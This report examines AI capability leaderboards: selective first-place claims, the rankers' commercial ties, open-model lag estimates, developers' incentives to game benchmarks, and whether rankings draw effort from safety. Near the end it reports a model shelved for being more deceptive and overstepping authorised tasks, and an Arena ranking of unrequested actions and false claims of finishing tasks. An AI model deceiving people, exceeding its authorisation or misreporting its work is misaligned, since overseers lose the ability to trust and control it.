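OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely mention their Arena ranks when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). On its subscription sales page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, Artificial Analysis lists Amazon, Google, Meta, MiniMax and Mistral among the organisations that have publicly cited its work.

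An outside ranking helps because readers have good reason to distrust a developer's own figures, since the developer decides which tests to report and how to prompt its model. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with the two founders of Artificial Analysis, Micah Hill-Smith says Google needed Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat GPT-4's score on MMLU, and did so by showing the model 32 worked examples in every topic. Artificial Analysis runs its tests the same way for every model.

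### First among which models?

Many more models can lead a category within a ranking than can lead the whole ranking. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says in its headline that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the top Intelligence Index score among open-weights models. GLM-5 scored 50 on version 4.0 of the index, three points more than the next open-weights model, Kimi K2.5. The proprietary models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher, at 53 and 51.

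GLM-5 also ranked first among open-weights models and sixth overall on Arena's coding leaderboard. Its rating of 1,449 was two points above Kimi K2.5's, so on the Elo scale it would win 50.3% of their comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6, rated 1,567, would beat GLM-5 about 66% of the time.

Hill-Smith says Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until the 95% confidence interval for an index score is no wider than plus or minus one point. GLM-5 may therefore have been level with GPT-5.2, even before allowing for luck in the choice of questions.

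Other filters go by size, hardware or country. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August (Willison, 2026), the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point less than GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters as Qwen. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Artificial Analysis called it "the most intelligent American open weights model" and the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Two Chinese open-weights models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B, had higher scores.

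These filters can be useful. A company that owns one H100 cares which model is best on that chip, and a government agency may be unable to use Chinese models. But an announcement can mislead readers when it makes the filter less prominent than the word "first".

Companies can make still more claims about their models by including price. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of index scores against cost per task, with a line through the models that no other model beats on both. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash was on that line with a score of 50 at about $0.03 per task, while the models with higher scores cost $0.40 to $3. Every model on the line is the best available at some budget, and the cheapest model is always on it, even if its score is low.

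Two developers can share first place. In April 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for the lead among open-weights models with scores of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Both were six points behind GPT-5.5.

Separate lists and filters create many possible first places. Artificial Analysis has 17 lists: its main index, ten components and six profession indexes. Ranking all models, open-weights models and American open-weights models separately on each list would give 51 first places. Arena has 13 leaderboards for uses such as web development, search and video editing, not counting filtered versions.

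A developer that can choose among many leaderboards after seeing the results will often find one that its model leads. Suppose 20 models are equally good and chance alone decides the winner of each of 13 independent leaderboards. Each model then has a 49% chance of coming first at least once. If a filter leaves only five of the models, each remaining model's chance rises to about 95%. The true chances are lower because real leaderboards overlap.

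Readers also need to know the version of the index to tell from advertised scores which model is better. GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 50, but on different tests. GLM-5's score came from version 4.0, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's came after version 4.1 had lowered the leading models' scores by about five points. xAI's Grok 4 scored 73 in July 2025, while the leading score in October 2026 was 58.

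Capability rankings also appear sooner than much of the evidence about safety. Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release. It scored Grok 4 within about a day, placing it ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both scored 70. Willison pointed out that by then xAI had not published a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's testing and limitations. An earlier model, Grok 3, had made headlines that same week for antisemitic output. The DeepLearning.AI article on GLM-5 gives the model's price, licence and benchmark results, but no safety results.

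Some developers are wary of composite scores. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that he has argued against averaging their benchmark scores when presenting them, because an average can hide an outlier.

### Who pays for the rankings

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and sells other services to two main groups. Companies that use AI buy data, reports and advice, and the cheaper subscription costs $417 a month per person. Companies that build AI pay for private tests of their products. Artificial Analysis also invites model developers to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support", so it can be working for a developer while ranking that developer's new model.

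Hill-Smith and his co-founder, George Cameron, launched the site as a side project in January 2024. Two years later it had just over 20 staff. Artificial Analysis lists eight backers, including the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Hugging Face co-founder Clem Delangue, and Andrew Ng of DeepLearning.AI. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which discloses Ng's investment, calls the index "an important measuring stick". Another backer, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, interviewed the founders for Latent Space. Some of the favourable coverage of the index comes from people with a financial interest in it.

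In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, began selling model developers and other companies evaluations based on its visitors' votes. The Next Web reports that annualised revenue from this service reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if they ran fewer tests.

Arena has also raised $250 million from investors. The January 2026 round, led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm, valued the company at $1.7 billion, three times its value seven months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, infers from Arena's fast growth that much of the early revenue came from a few large customers, including leading AI developers.

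These arrangements could lead a ranking company to favour its customers. They don't show that either company has done so, and both have published rules against it. Artificial Analysis does not let developers pay for results, changes to the method or a place on the site. Its staff also run tests through accounts that developers can't identify, to check that customers get the same model that the developer supplied for early testing. Hill-Smith says that no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals aren't cheating.

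Arena has promised to use the same method for every public model, whether or not its developer is a customer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out further rules:

- Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.
- A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a rank.
- At least 20% of the comparisons must be between two public models.
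- The ranking software is open-source, and Arena releases part of the voting data.

Outsiders can check Arena's calculation, but only on the votes it releases. Arena's rules also let developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model. This practice drew criticism after Willison and others reported that the Llama 4 model at the top of the ranking differed from the one Meta released.

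Arena's listing rules also suit marketing campaigns. A developer can have a preliminary score on launch day, before the model is generally available, if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical.

Sacra argues that Arena's business depends on neutrality, because developers would have little reason to buy its evaluations if they thought rivals could pay for a better rank. This discourages Arena from favouring one developer over another. It does less to discourage choices that suit all the paying developers, such as adding more categories in which they can come first or keeping safety out of the headline score. Customers would have little reason to complain about these choices, since none would lose ground to a rival.

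Private testing can also help a customer even if the public score is unbiased. A developer that pays to find its model's weaknesses before launch can fix them and then earn a higher rank under the same rules as everyone else. Arena offers flexible prices to non-profit organisations and developers of open-weights models, which reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of richer developers.

The companies that write the tests also have commercial ties. The Next Web names Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, among the companies that help developers refine their models late in training. Surge therefore has customers with an interest in how models do on its test.

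### What buyers do with them

Much of the evidence that companies buy models because of their rank comes from businesses that profit from the rankings. Artificial Analysis says that thousands of enterprises consult its website every day when choosing AI technology, though they may still buy a lower-ranked model. It also lists the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the OECD among the organisations that have cited it, but a citation in an economist's paper does not show that purchasing departments rely on the index.

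Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in LMArena's first funding round, presents the platform on its website as a step towards AI reliable enough for hospitals and courts. This is a forecast by a part-owner and includes no example of a hospital choosing a model by its rank.

There is more direct evidence that companies run their own tests. Cameron says that Artificial Analysis creates and runs private benchmarks to enterprises' specifications. A company that pays for this has presumably decided that the public index isn't enough for its purposes. Hill-Smith had the same problem as a buyer in 2023, while building a multi-stage legal research assistant. He needed the cheapest model that was good enough for each stage, and found that every part of the work required benchmarking.

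Sacra describes products, including LangSmith and Braintrust, that companies use to test models on their own tasks. Some keep checking the models' answers after the system goes into use. If such tools become standard, Sacra expects companies to consult public leaderboards only occasionally. It also says that buyers in regulated industries often want safety checks, detection of invented facts and records for auditors more than a high rank. That is an analyst's judgement, without survey figures behind it.

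People can combine public rankings with private tests. When DeepSeek V4 Flash came out, Willison saw on the Artificial Analysis chart that it might be the best value available, so he tried it on his usual test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle. The picture was disappointing at the default setting but much better at a higher reasoning setting. A company could similarly take a shortlist of models from an index and test them on a few hundred of its own documents.

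Arena's Max service uses ranking data to choose models directly. It is trained on millions of visitors' votes and sends each request to the model it predicts will do best, so customers don't have to read a leaderboard. Arena now both ranks models and directs paying work to them.

### Does a higher rank bring more customers?

Gordienko and colleagues write that a model's rank "correlates with commercial adoption". They cite *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang and colleagues, 2024), which is a general review of how researchers test models, not a study of what companies buy.

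Even a strong correlation between a model's rank and its number of customers wouldn't show that rank attracts customers. A better model would probably score higher on tests and attract more customers even if nobody published a ranking. A large developer can also afford both a better model and more advertising. To measure the effect of rank, a researcher would need cases where the rank changed but the model didn't.

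Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index raised GPT-6 Astra's score and lowered GLM-5.3's. To see whether the revision affected use, a researcher could compare how much customers used each model in the weeks before and after it. Some of the data could come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models and publishes rankings based partly on live traffic.

If models that lost points also lost customers, while the others did not, that would be good evidence that the score influences buyers, though the losses could have other causes. Prices change and new models appear within weeks, and the new tests in version 5.0 also gave buyers real information. A customer who left GLM-5.3 because of its science results might have left even without a composite score.

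### How far behind are open models?

People also use composite scores in policy debates. Governments considering restrictions on open-weights models want to know how far these models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag is short, supporters of open models can say that businesses and researchers have a serious alternative to a few large companies. Those worried about misuse can use the same short lag to argue that any dangerous ability will soon be available to everyone.

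Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for open models. Its September edition says they have "caught up" on capability and price, citing version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, on which the best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. The top four models on that index were closed and the next four were open.

"Caught up" is a generous description of a model in fifth place, though Mozilla does state the gap. The claim also depended on which tests the index used. Eight weeks later, version 5.0 of the index put the best open-weights model 12 points behind.

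Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoids part of this problem by measuring the lag in days. For each open-weights model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which he uses instead of the Intelligence Index. He makes no policy argument himself.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weights models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weights model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

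The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. The lag also changes in jumps when a model's score changes, because the best closed score stays flat until a better model arrives, and every open model that scores between two successive records gets the same date. One extra point could shorten an open model's lag by months if it took the model past an old record, or make no difference.

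Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag on its Capabilities Index since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 scores on 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public data from those with private data.

| Estimate | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
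| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates cover different periods, so they shouldn't match exactly. But the last two come from the same analysis, and the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests. This may be because developers of open-weights models train more for public benchmarks, or because the private tests cover abilities in which open models are weaker. Either explanation would fit version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, in which the private share rose and the gap widened. Lambert had already written that he would sooner bet that an earlier version of the index was "a bit unrepresentative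 of the true frontier" than believe that open models were closer than ever.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the lag behind the best existing models longer. A lag averaged over many abilities may also be wrong for the specific ability a policy concerns, such as hacking.

His figures are more useful for comparing open models with each other, since they are all scored on the same tests. If the US barred Chinese open-weights models, for example, Americans who switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would drop from the level closed models reached in September to the level they had reached 84 days earlier, in June.

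## How developers respond to rankings

A developer that wants a higher score on a weighted mean can estimate how much a project would raise it by multiplying the points the project would add to a component by that component's weight. A team with one month and three possible projects could use these estimates to choose between them.

| Project | Points gained on the project's own test | Weight in the index | Index points gained |
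|---|---|---|---|
| Better coding | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Better reading of long documents | 4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| More reliable refusal of dangerous requests | Any number | 0% | 0 |

A developer would raise the index most by spending the month on coding, even though the same month would produce twice as much improvement in reading documents. A large improvement in refusals would raise the index no more than a small one.

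These values change as work continues, because the first gains are usually the easiest. If a second month of coding work would add only one point, that month would be worth 0.15, and the team should switch to documents. A developer that cared only about the index would keep moving effort between the counted components until another month was worth about the same on each, and would never work on refusals.

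Real developers have other goals too, so the calculation shows the direction of the incentive an index creates but not its strength. The incentive is probably strongest near the top, where a few tenths of a point can matter. In October 2026, one point separated the top two models on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Jobs in which only some tasks count

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the same problem for employees. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on other work, such as encouraging curiosity. A bonus for the measured tasks can therefore make the teacher's work less valuable overall, and the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary.

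The argument holds only if the tasks compete for the same time or attention. If preparing pupils for a reading test also makes them more curious, the bonus helps with both. Similarly, an AI index that ignores safety reduces safety work only if capability work uses staff, computing power or time that would otherwise have gone to safety.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt this analysis to benchmarks. An index maker chooses the weights, and a developer then decides how much to spend on activities such as collecting training examples. For an index with a single test, the best weight is

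v = w × x / (x + r × s),

where w is the value to society of a point on the test, x measures how cheaply effort raises the score, s is the variance of the score due to chance, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If x is 4 and r × s is 1, the weight should be 80% of the test's social value. If noise raises r × s to 4, it should be only 50%, because a heavy weight on a noisy test makes the developer's reward depend too much on luck.

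Work to raise one test score can also raise others, and may improve qualities that the index leaves out. For example, better instruction following might raise a model's capability score and make it more likely to obey a safety rule, but it might also make the model more likely to obey a criminal.

Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cheapest way to improve models' answers to individual questions in a set of older benchmarks, including MMLU. For about half the questions, it was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. For a third it was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and for 14% it was more initial training on large amounts of text. They conclude that equal weights would steer developers towards the questions on which fine-tuning improves answers. The estimates come from models with four billion parameters, and costs may be quite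 different for the largest models.

The paper used 1,500 workers' preferences about which tasks AI should take over or help with to decide which questions matter to society. It acknowledges that this leaves out many people's interests, as well as safety risks to others. An index maker could use the same formula and give safety a high social value, but someone would first have to choose that value.

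### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without seeing the questions by training on the test task, which means preparing the model for the benchmark's kind of task and format. This differs from training on the test set, which uses the actual questions. For a command-line benchmark, a developer might write thousands of new command-line tasks and reward the model for passing automatic checks similar to the benchmark's. Training on the test task is hard to detect, and benchmark rules often don't forbid it.

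Such training can teach a useful skill. It becomes a problem for a ranking when it raises the score much more than it improves the model elsewhere, or when some developers do far more of it than others.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They kept the training budget fixed and varied the share of examples that came from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a score can double without much general progress, but not that Arena's voters would have noticed the same improvement.

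Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat this kind of training as a game between developers. Each developer has a model of fixed underlying ability and chooses how much to spend on preparing it for the benchmark. A higher rank brings a larger reward. The developers know each other's abilities, but the index maker sees only the scores. Chen and colleagues make three main assumptions about preparation:

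- With equal preparation, the abler model scores higher.
- Each extra unit of preparation helps less than the last.
- The extra preparation that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

In a game-theoretic model of developers competing for rank, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer would want to change while the others kept theirs. If one exists, no developer spends anything on the benchmark, and the ranking reflects ability. But no equilibrium exists if, anywhere in the ranking, a developer could overtake the next model by spending less than the higher rank is worth.

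Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and B's developer could take the lead for $1 million if A's developer spends nothing. B's developer will spend the $1 million, A's developer will spend enough to regain the lead, and B's will spend more to take it back. Once retaking the lead would cost B's developer more than $10 million, it does best to spend nothing. But A's developer then has no reason to keep spending either, and once it stops, B's developer can again take the lead for $1 million.

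Developers can't recover money they have already spent on training, but they face the same choice with each new model. The proof covers only definite levels of spending, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their spending at random.

The pressure on developers also depends on which ranks are rewarded. If only first place is rewarded, the pressure falls on developers whose models are near the top. If every place in the top ten is rewarded equally, it falls on those whose models are around tenth place. The pressure is greatest when models' scores are close together, as they are on a saturated test or on one so hard that every model does badly.

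Whether current benchmarks lack an equilibrium depends on what a rank is worth, which Chen and colleagues didn't measure. They did estimate, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, that 18 training steps with eight examples each would be enough to change the order of two models on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Almost any commercial reward would justify training on 144 examples. Overtaking a rival is likely to take much more work on benchmarks such as FrontierCode, where each practice task needs a software project and a way to check the result.

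In one proposed remedy, called tune-before-test, the index maker trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it, so that all the models have already made the easy gains. On Winogrande, after 3,000 steps of this shared training, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the order of any two models. The figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to the models' results, so its rough size is more informative than its exact value.

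Less shared training might be enough to remove the incentive to overtake. In one example, where a higher rank is worth 1,000 training steps, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four shared steps would be enough.

### Could an index maker tune closed models?

Chen and colleagues used models with downloadable weights, so they could do the training themselves. For a closed model, an index maker would need the developer's cooperation. If the developer offered a fine-tuning service for that model, the index maker could use it, but would have to hand over its training data and trust the developer to apply the same method as everyone else. An independent auditor inside each developer could check the method, but this would be expensive.

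The index maker would also need enough training data. Shared training for 3,000 steps uses 24,000 examples, while Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks. Language models could write practice tasks, but research-level tasks with reliable automatic checks are hard to produce in such numbers.

Even if the training worked, the index would rank models that nobody can buy. A company that plans to use a model as sold wants to know how that version performs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not clearly separate a model's general ability from how well it adapts during the evaluation.

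Tune-before-test therefore looks practical for a leaderboard of open-weights models on benchmarks with large training sets. The old Open LLM Leaderboard could have used it for some of its tests. It doesn't look practical for the current Artificial Analysis index, where closed models lead and several tests have fewer than 150 tasks. An index maker could instead give every developer the same practice tasks well before the test. This would reduce differences in preparation, but developers could still spend different amounts on it.

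### Can secret tests reward abilities outside the index?

Even a benchmark that nobody has trained for covers only some of the abilities that matter. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, studies how an index maker might encourage work on the others. It models the problem as a game in which the index maker knows about some relevant tasks, the developer knows about others, and there may be important tasks that neither has thought of. The index maker announces how it will choose the test, the developer builds a model, and the model is then tested.

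If the index maker publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by building the model that scores highest on that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set that omits relevant tasks can guarantee that this model is the best one for society. A different model could always have been far better on an omitted task, and the developer would have had no reason to build it.

When a test is secret and chosen at random, a developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. Suppose it expects a mathematics task with 50% probability, a coding task with 30% and a test of resistance to manipulation with 20%. It will put some work into making its model resist manipulation even if the index maker has no such test, as long as the developer doesn't know that.

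Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4 × B × d,

where B is the largest difference between any two models on any task, and d is the distance between the developer's expectations and the tasks' true importance. To find d, add up the absolute differences and halve the total. If the true importance of the three tasks is 40%, 30% and 30%, d is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, and the loss is at most 0.4B.

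The benefit depends partly on the developer overestimating what the index maker can test, and that ignorance doesn't last. Each round of testing reveals some tasks. For a developer that starts with correct beliefs about what matters, the limit on the loss after t rounds becomes

4 × B × kt / (kt + n),

where k is the number of tasks revealed in each round and n is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 16 revealed each time, the limit is about 0.15B after one round. After about eight rounds it reaches B. The loss can't exceed B anyway, so from then on the formula gives no protection.

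Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. Halving the number of tasks roughly doubles the variance due to the choice of tasks. The longer-term solution is to keep adding tests for neglected abilities. Index makers might discover these abilities through reports of failures in everyday use.

Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the index maker initially had tests for only four. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds if no new kinds of test were added, but rose and then fell if they were. The simulated developer had to divide a fixed amount of capacity between skills, so the results depend on the same competition for effort as Holmström and Milgrom's analysis.

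In the simulation, the worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update the test slowly. Truong and colleagues think many benchmarks do this by default. They report that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of its index's weight to tests with private questions or answers. It still names every test and describes what each one covers, so developers know that none of them measures refusals. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on the answers, but it doesn't give developers a reason to work on abilities outside the index.

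To provide that reason, Artificial Analysis would have to keep some kinds of task secret as well. Readers would know less about what the score meant, and the score would be harder for outsiders to check. A compromise might be to publish most of the index, reserve a small share for surprise tests, and describe each test after the results come out.

### Do developers become more alike?

If every developer works towards the same ranking, their models might end up with the same strengths. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examine when this would happen. In their game, developers divide their investment among several abilities, and each tries to win as large a share of head-to-head comparisons as possible, after allowing for the cost of the investment.

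Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each ability can end up with identical models, but differences between them can lead them to specialise. In one example with two equally weighted abilities, each developer is four times as effective at improving one ability as the other, and invests only in the one it improves more effectively. Giving an ability more weight in the index still makes improving it more valuable to every developer.

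Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations from March 2024 to September 2026, focusing on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by ten more points in one category than in another, its next release gained on average 4.8 more points in the category where it was further behind, after allowing for differences between developers, categories and periods. The pattern appeared for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Raman and colleagues found that noise alone probably couldn't explain it, although an unluckily low rating does tend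 to rise next time.

Yet some strengths and weaknesses lasted. To find them, Raman and colleagues removed each developer's overall quality and each category's overall difficulty from the ratings. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above the expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, always did better than expected in creative writing.

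They also used traffic data from OpenRouter to see which models people used. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader received 70% of the traffic, but customers spread their use more widely over time. The effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared market shares, rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 1.9.

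These results would make sense if developers study the rankings and fix their models' weaknesses. They would also make sense if customers complain about the same weaknesses, or if companies copy each other's methods. Raman and colleagues don't claim that rankings caused the pattern. None of the eight categories measures safety, so the data can't show whether developers caught up or fell behind in that area.

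### Private variants and Llama 4

A developer can also improve its rank by choosing which model to submit. On Chatbot Arena, a developer could test variants privately, see the results, release the variant it liked best and keep the other scores secret. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for images. Google had tested ten on the main site between January and March.

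Choosing the best variant raises the published rating partly through luck and partly because some variants really do please voters more. If all the variants are equally good, and chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of six points, the best of ten will be rated about nine points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 12. Fresh votes remove only the part of the advantage due to luck. LMArena considers such selection useful because it helps developers find their best models.

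Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much a developer can gain from testing multiple variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures conflict. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

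A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could account for LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the variants, or far fewer votes.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the identical copies' error margins overlapped, so the ratings did not show that either was better. But a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained several places by luck.

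Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competed on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as LMArena's system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

In the best-known case, Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick gave a rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", not the standard version that people could download (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked only 32nd a week after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

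Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and that the model's name included "Experimental". But Meta hadn't explained that the rating didn't apply to the model it was releasing. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

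Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) provides for removing a model if the public version differs from the one voters tested before release, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Scores based on pre-release votes also stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the benefit of luck.

Developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw any of them. Arena gives them the private results and shares conversation data to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and setting a fixed limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time, but Arena's rules do neither. A developer can therefore still test many variants and choose the one Arena's voters like best, as long as it releases that one.

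### Near-copies on a public leaderboard

Publishing every result wouldn't remove the advantage of submitting many models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that openly enters several copies, or near-copies, of one model, and calls the main benefit the lottery ticket effect. If 20 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them adds a copy, it has two of the 21 entries, and its chance rises to about 9.5%.

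Arena's ratings are close enough for this to matter. At the time of the paper, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of comparisons, a gap of about 56 points. A copy also changes other models' matches, which can help or hurt its developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect becomes small as the number of votes grows.

The analysis assumes that voters behave exactly as Arena's statistical model predicts, so the advantage comes only from the limited number of votes, not from biased voters or a faulty formula. A copy also gives its developer another chance in every filtered ranking it qualifies for.

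Hays and colleagues propose a system called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which every developer must rank its own models. If the votes put those models in a different order, the system gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,500 and copy 2 scores 1,515, both get 1,500. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps its 1,515. Either way, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 earned by itself, so entering a second copy gives the developer no advantage.

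The protection is approximate because a copy still slightly affects the other matches. The most a developer can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair of models, so halving the maximum gain takes four times as many votes. A developer can also lose points by mistakenly ranking a weaker model of its own above a better one, because the better model may end up with the weaker one's score. In simulations, however, the system made the overall ranking more accurate even when developers made some such mistakes.

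### Do rankings draw effort away from safety?

The case that rankings reduce safety work is mostly inference. It is well documented that the main capability indices give little or no weight to safety, and that at least some developers work specifically to improve their ranks, as Meta did with Llama 4. The case also assumes that this work uses resources that would otherwise have gone to safety, and that other pressures don't offset the loss.

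The studies described here offer no direct evidence for those assumptions, because none has figures on how developers divide their staff, computing power and time, or on how that division changes when a ranking becomes more important. Chen and colleagues' game includes only one kind of ability, Raman and colleagues' data have no safety category, and Singh and colleagues counted submissions to Arena. These studies show how developers might compete, or have competed, on capability, but not what they gave up to do so.

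The launch of Grok 4 fits the inference. The model had an index score within about a day, while xAI had still not published a model card. That suggests safety documents were a low priority for the launch, but xAI might have behaved the same way without any index.

The Artificial Analysis index gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucinations. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's rose between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Both companies faced the same weight, so the index can't explain the difference by itself.

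Some evidence also suggests that developers do not simply race for rank. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

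OpenAI gave up the planned launch and any rank the model would have earned in October. A developer that cared only about capability rankings would have had no reason to do that. The decision shows that a safety standard can override the incentive to rank highly at release. It is weaker evidence of effort on safety during development, because a company could neglect safety for months and still refuse to release the result.

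Anthropic took a smaller risk with the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. The classifiers could have moved the model out of first place if Artificial Analysis had counted blocked questions as failures.

Developers also have reasons to work on safety that capability indexes don't reflect, including lawsuits, regulation and customers who want reliable products. These reasons may be stronger or weaker than the incentive to rank highly. Counting safety papers or staff wouldn't show which, because both can grow while safety's share of a developer's total effort shrinks.

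In October 2026 Arena introduced an alignment ranking that covers actions the user didn't ask for, statements attributed to the wrong source and false claims to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. This may let researchers gather better evidence by measuring these behaviours in models released before and after that date, and comparing them with similar failures that Arena doesn't rank. If the ranked failures fell faster at several companies, that would be good evidence that rankings direct safety effort. The researchers would need their own tests, since developers might just learn to do well on Arena's.

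## Reporting safety results beside capability rankings

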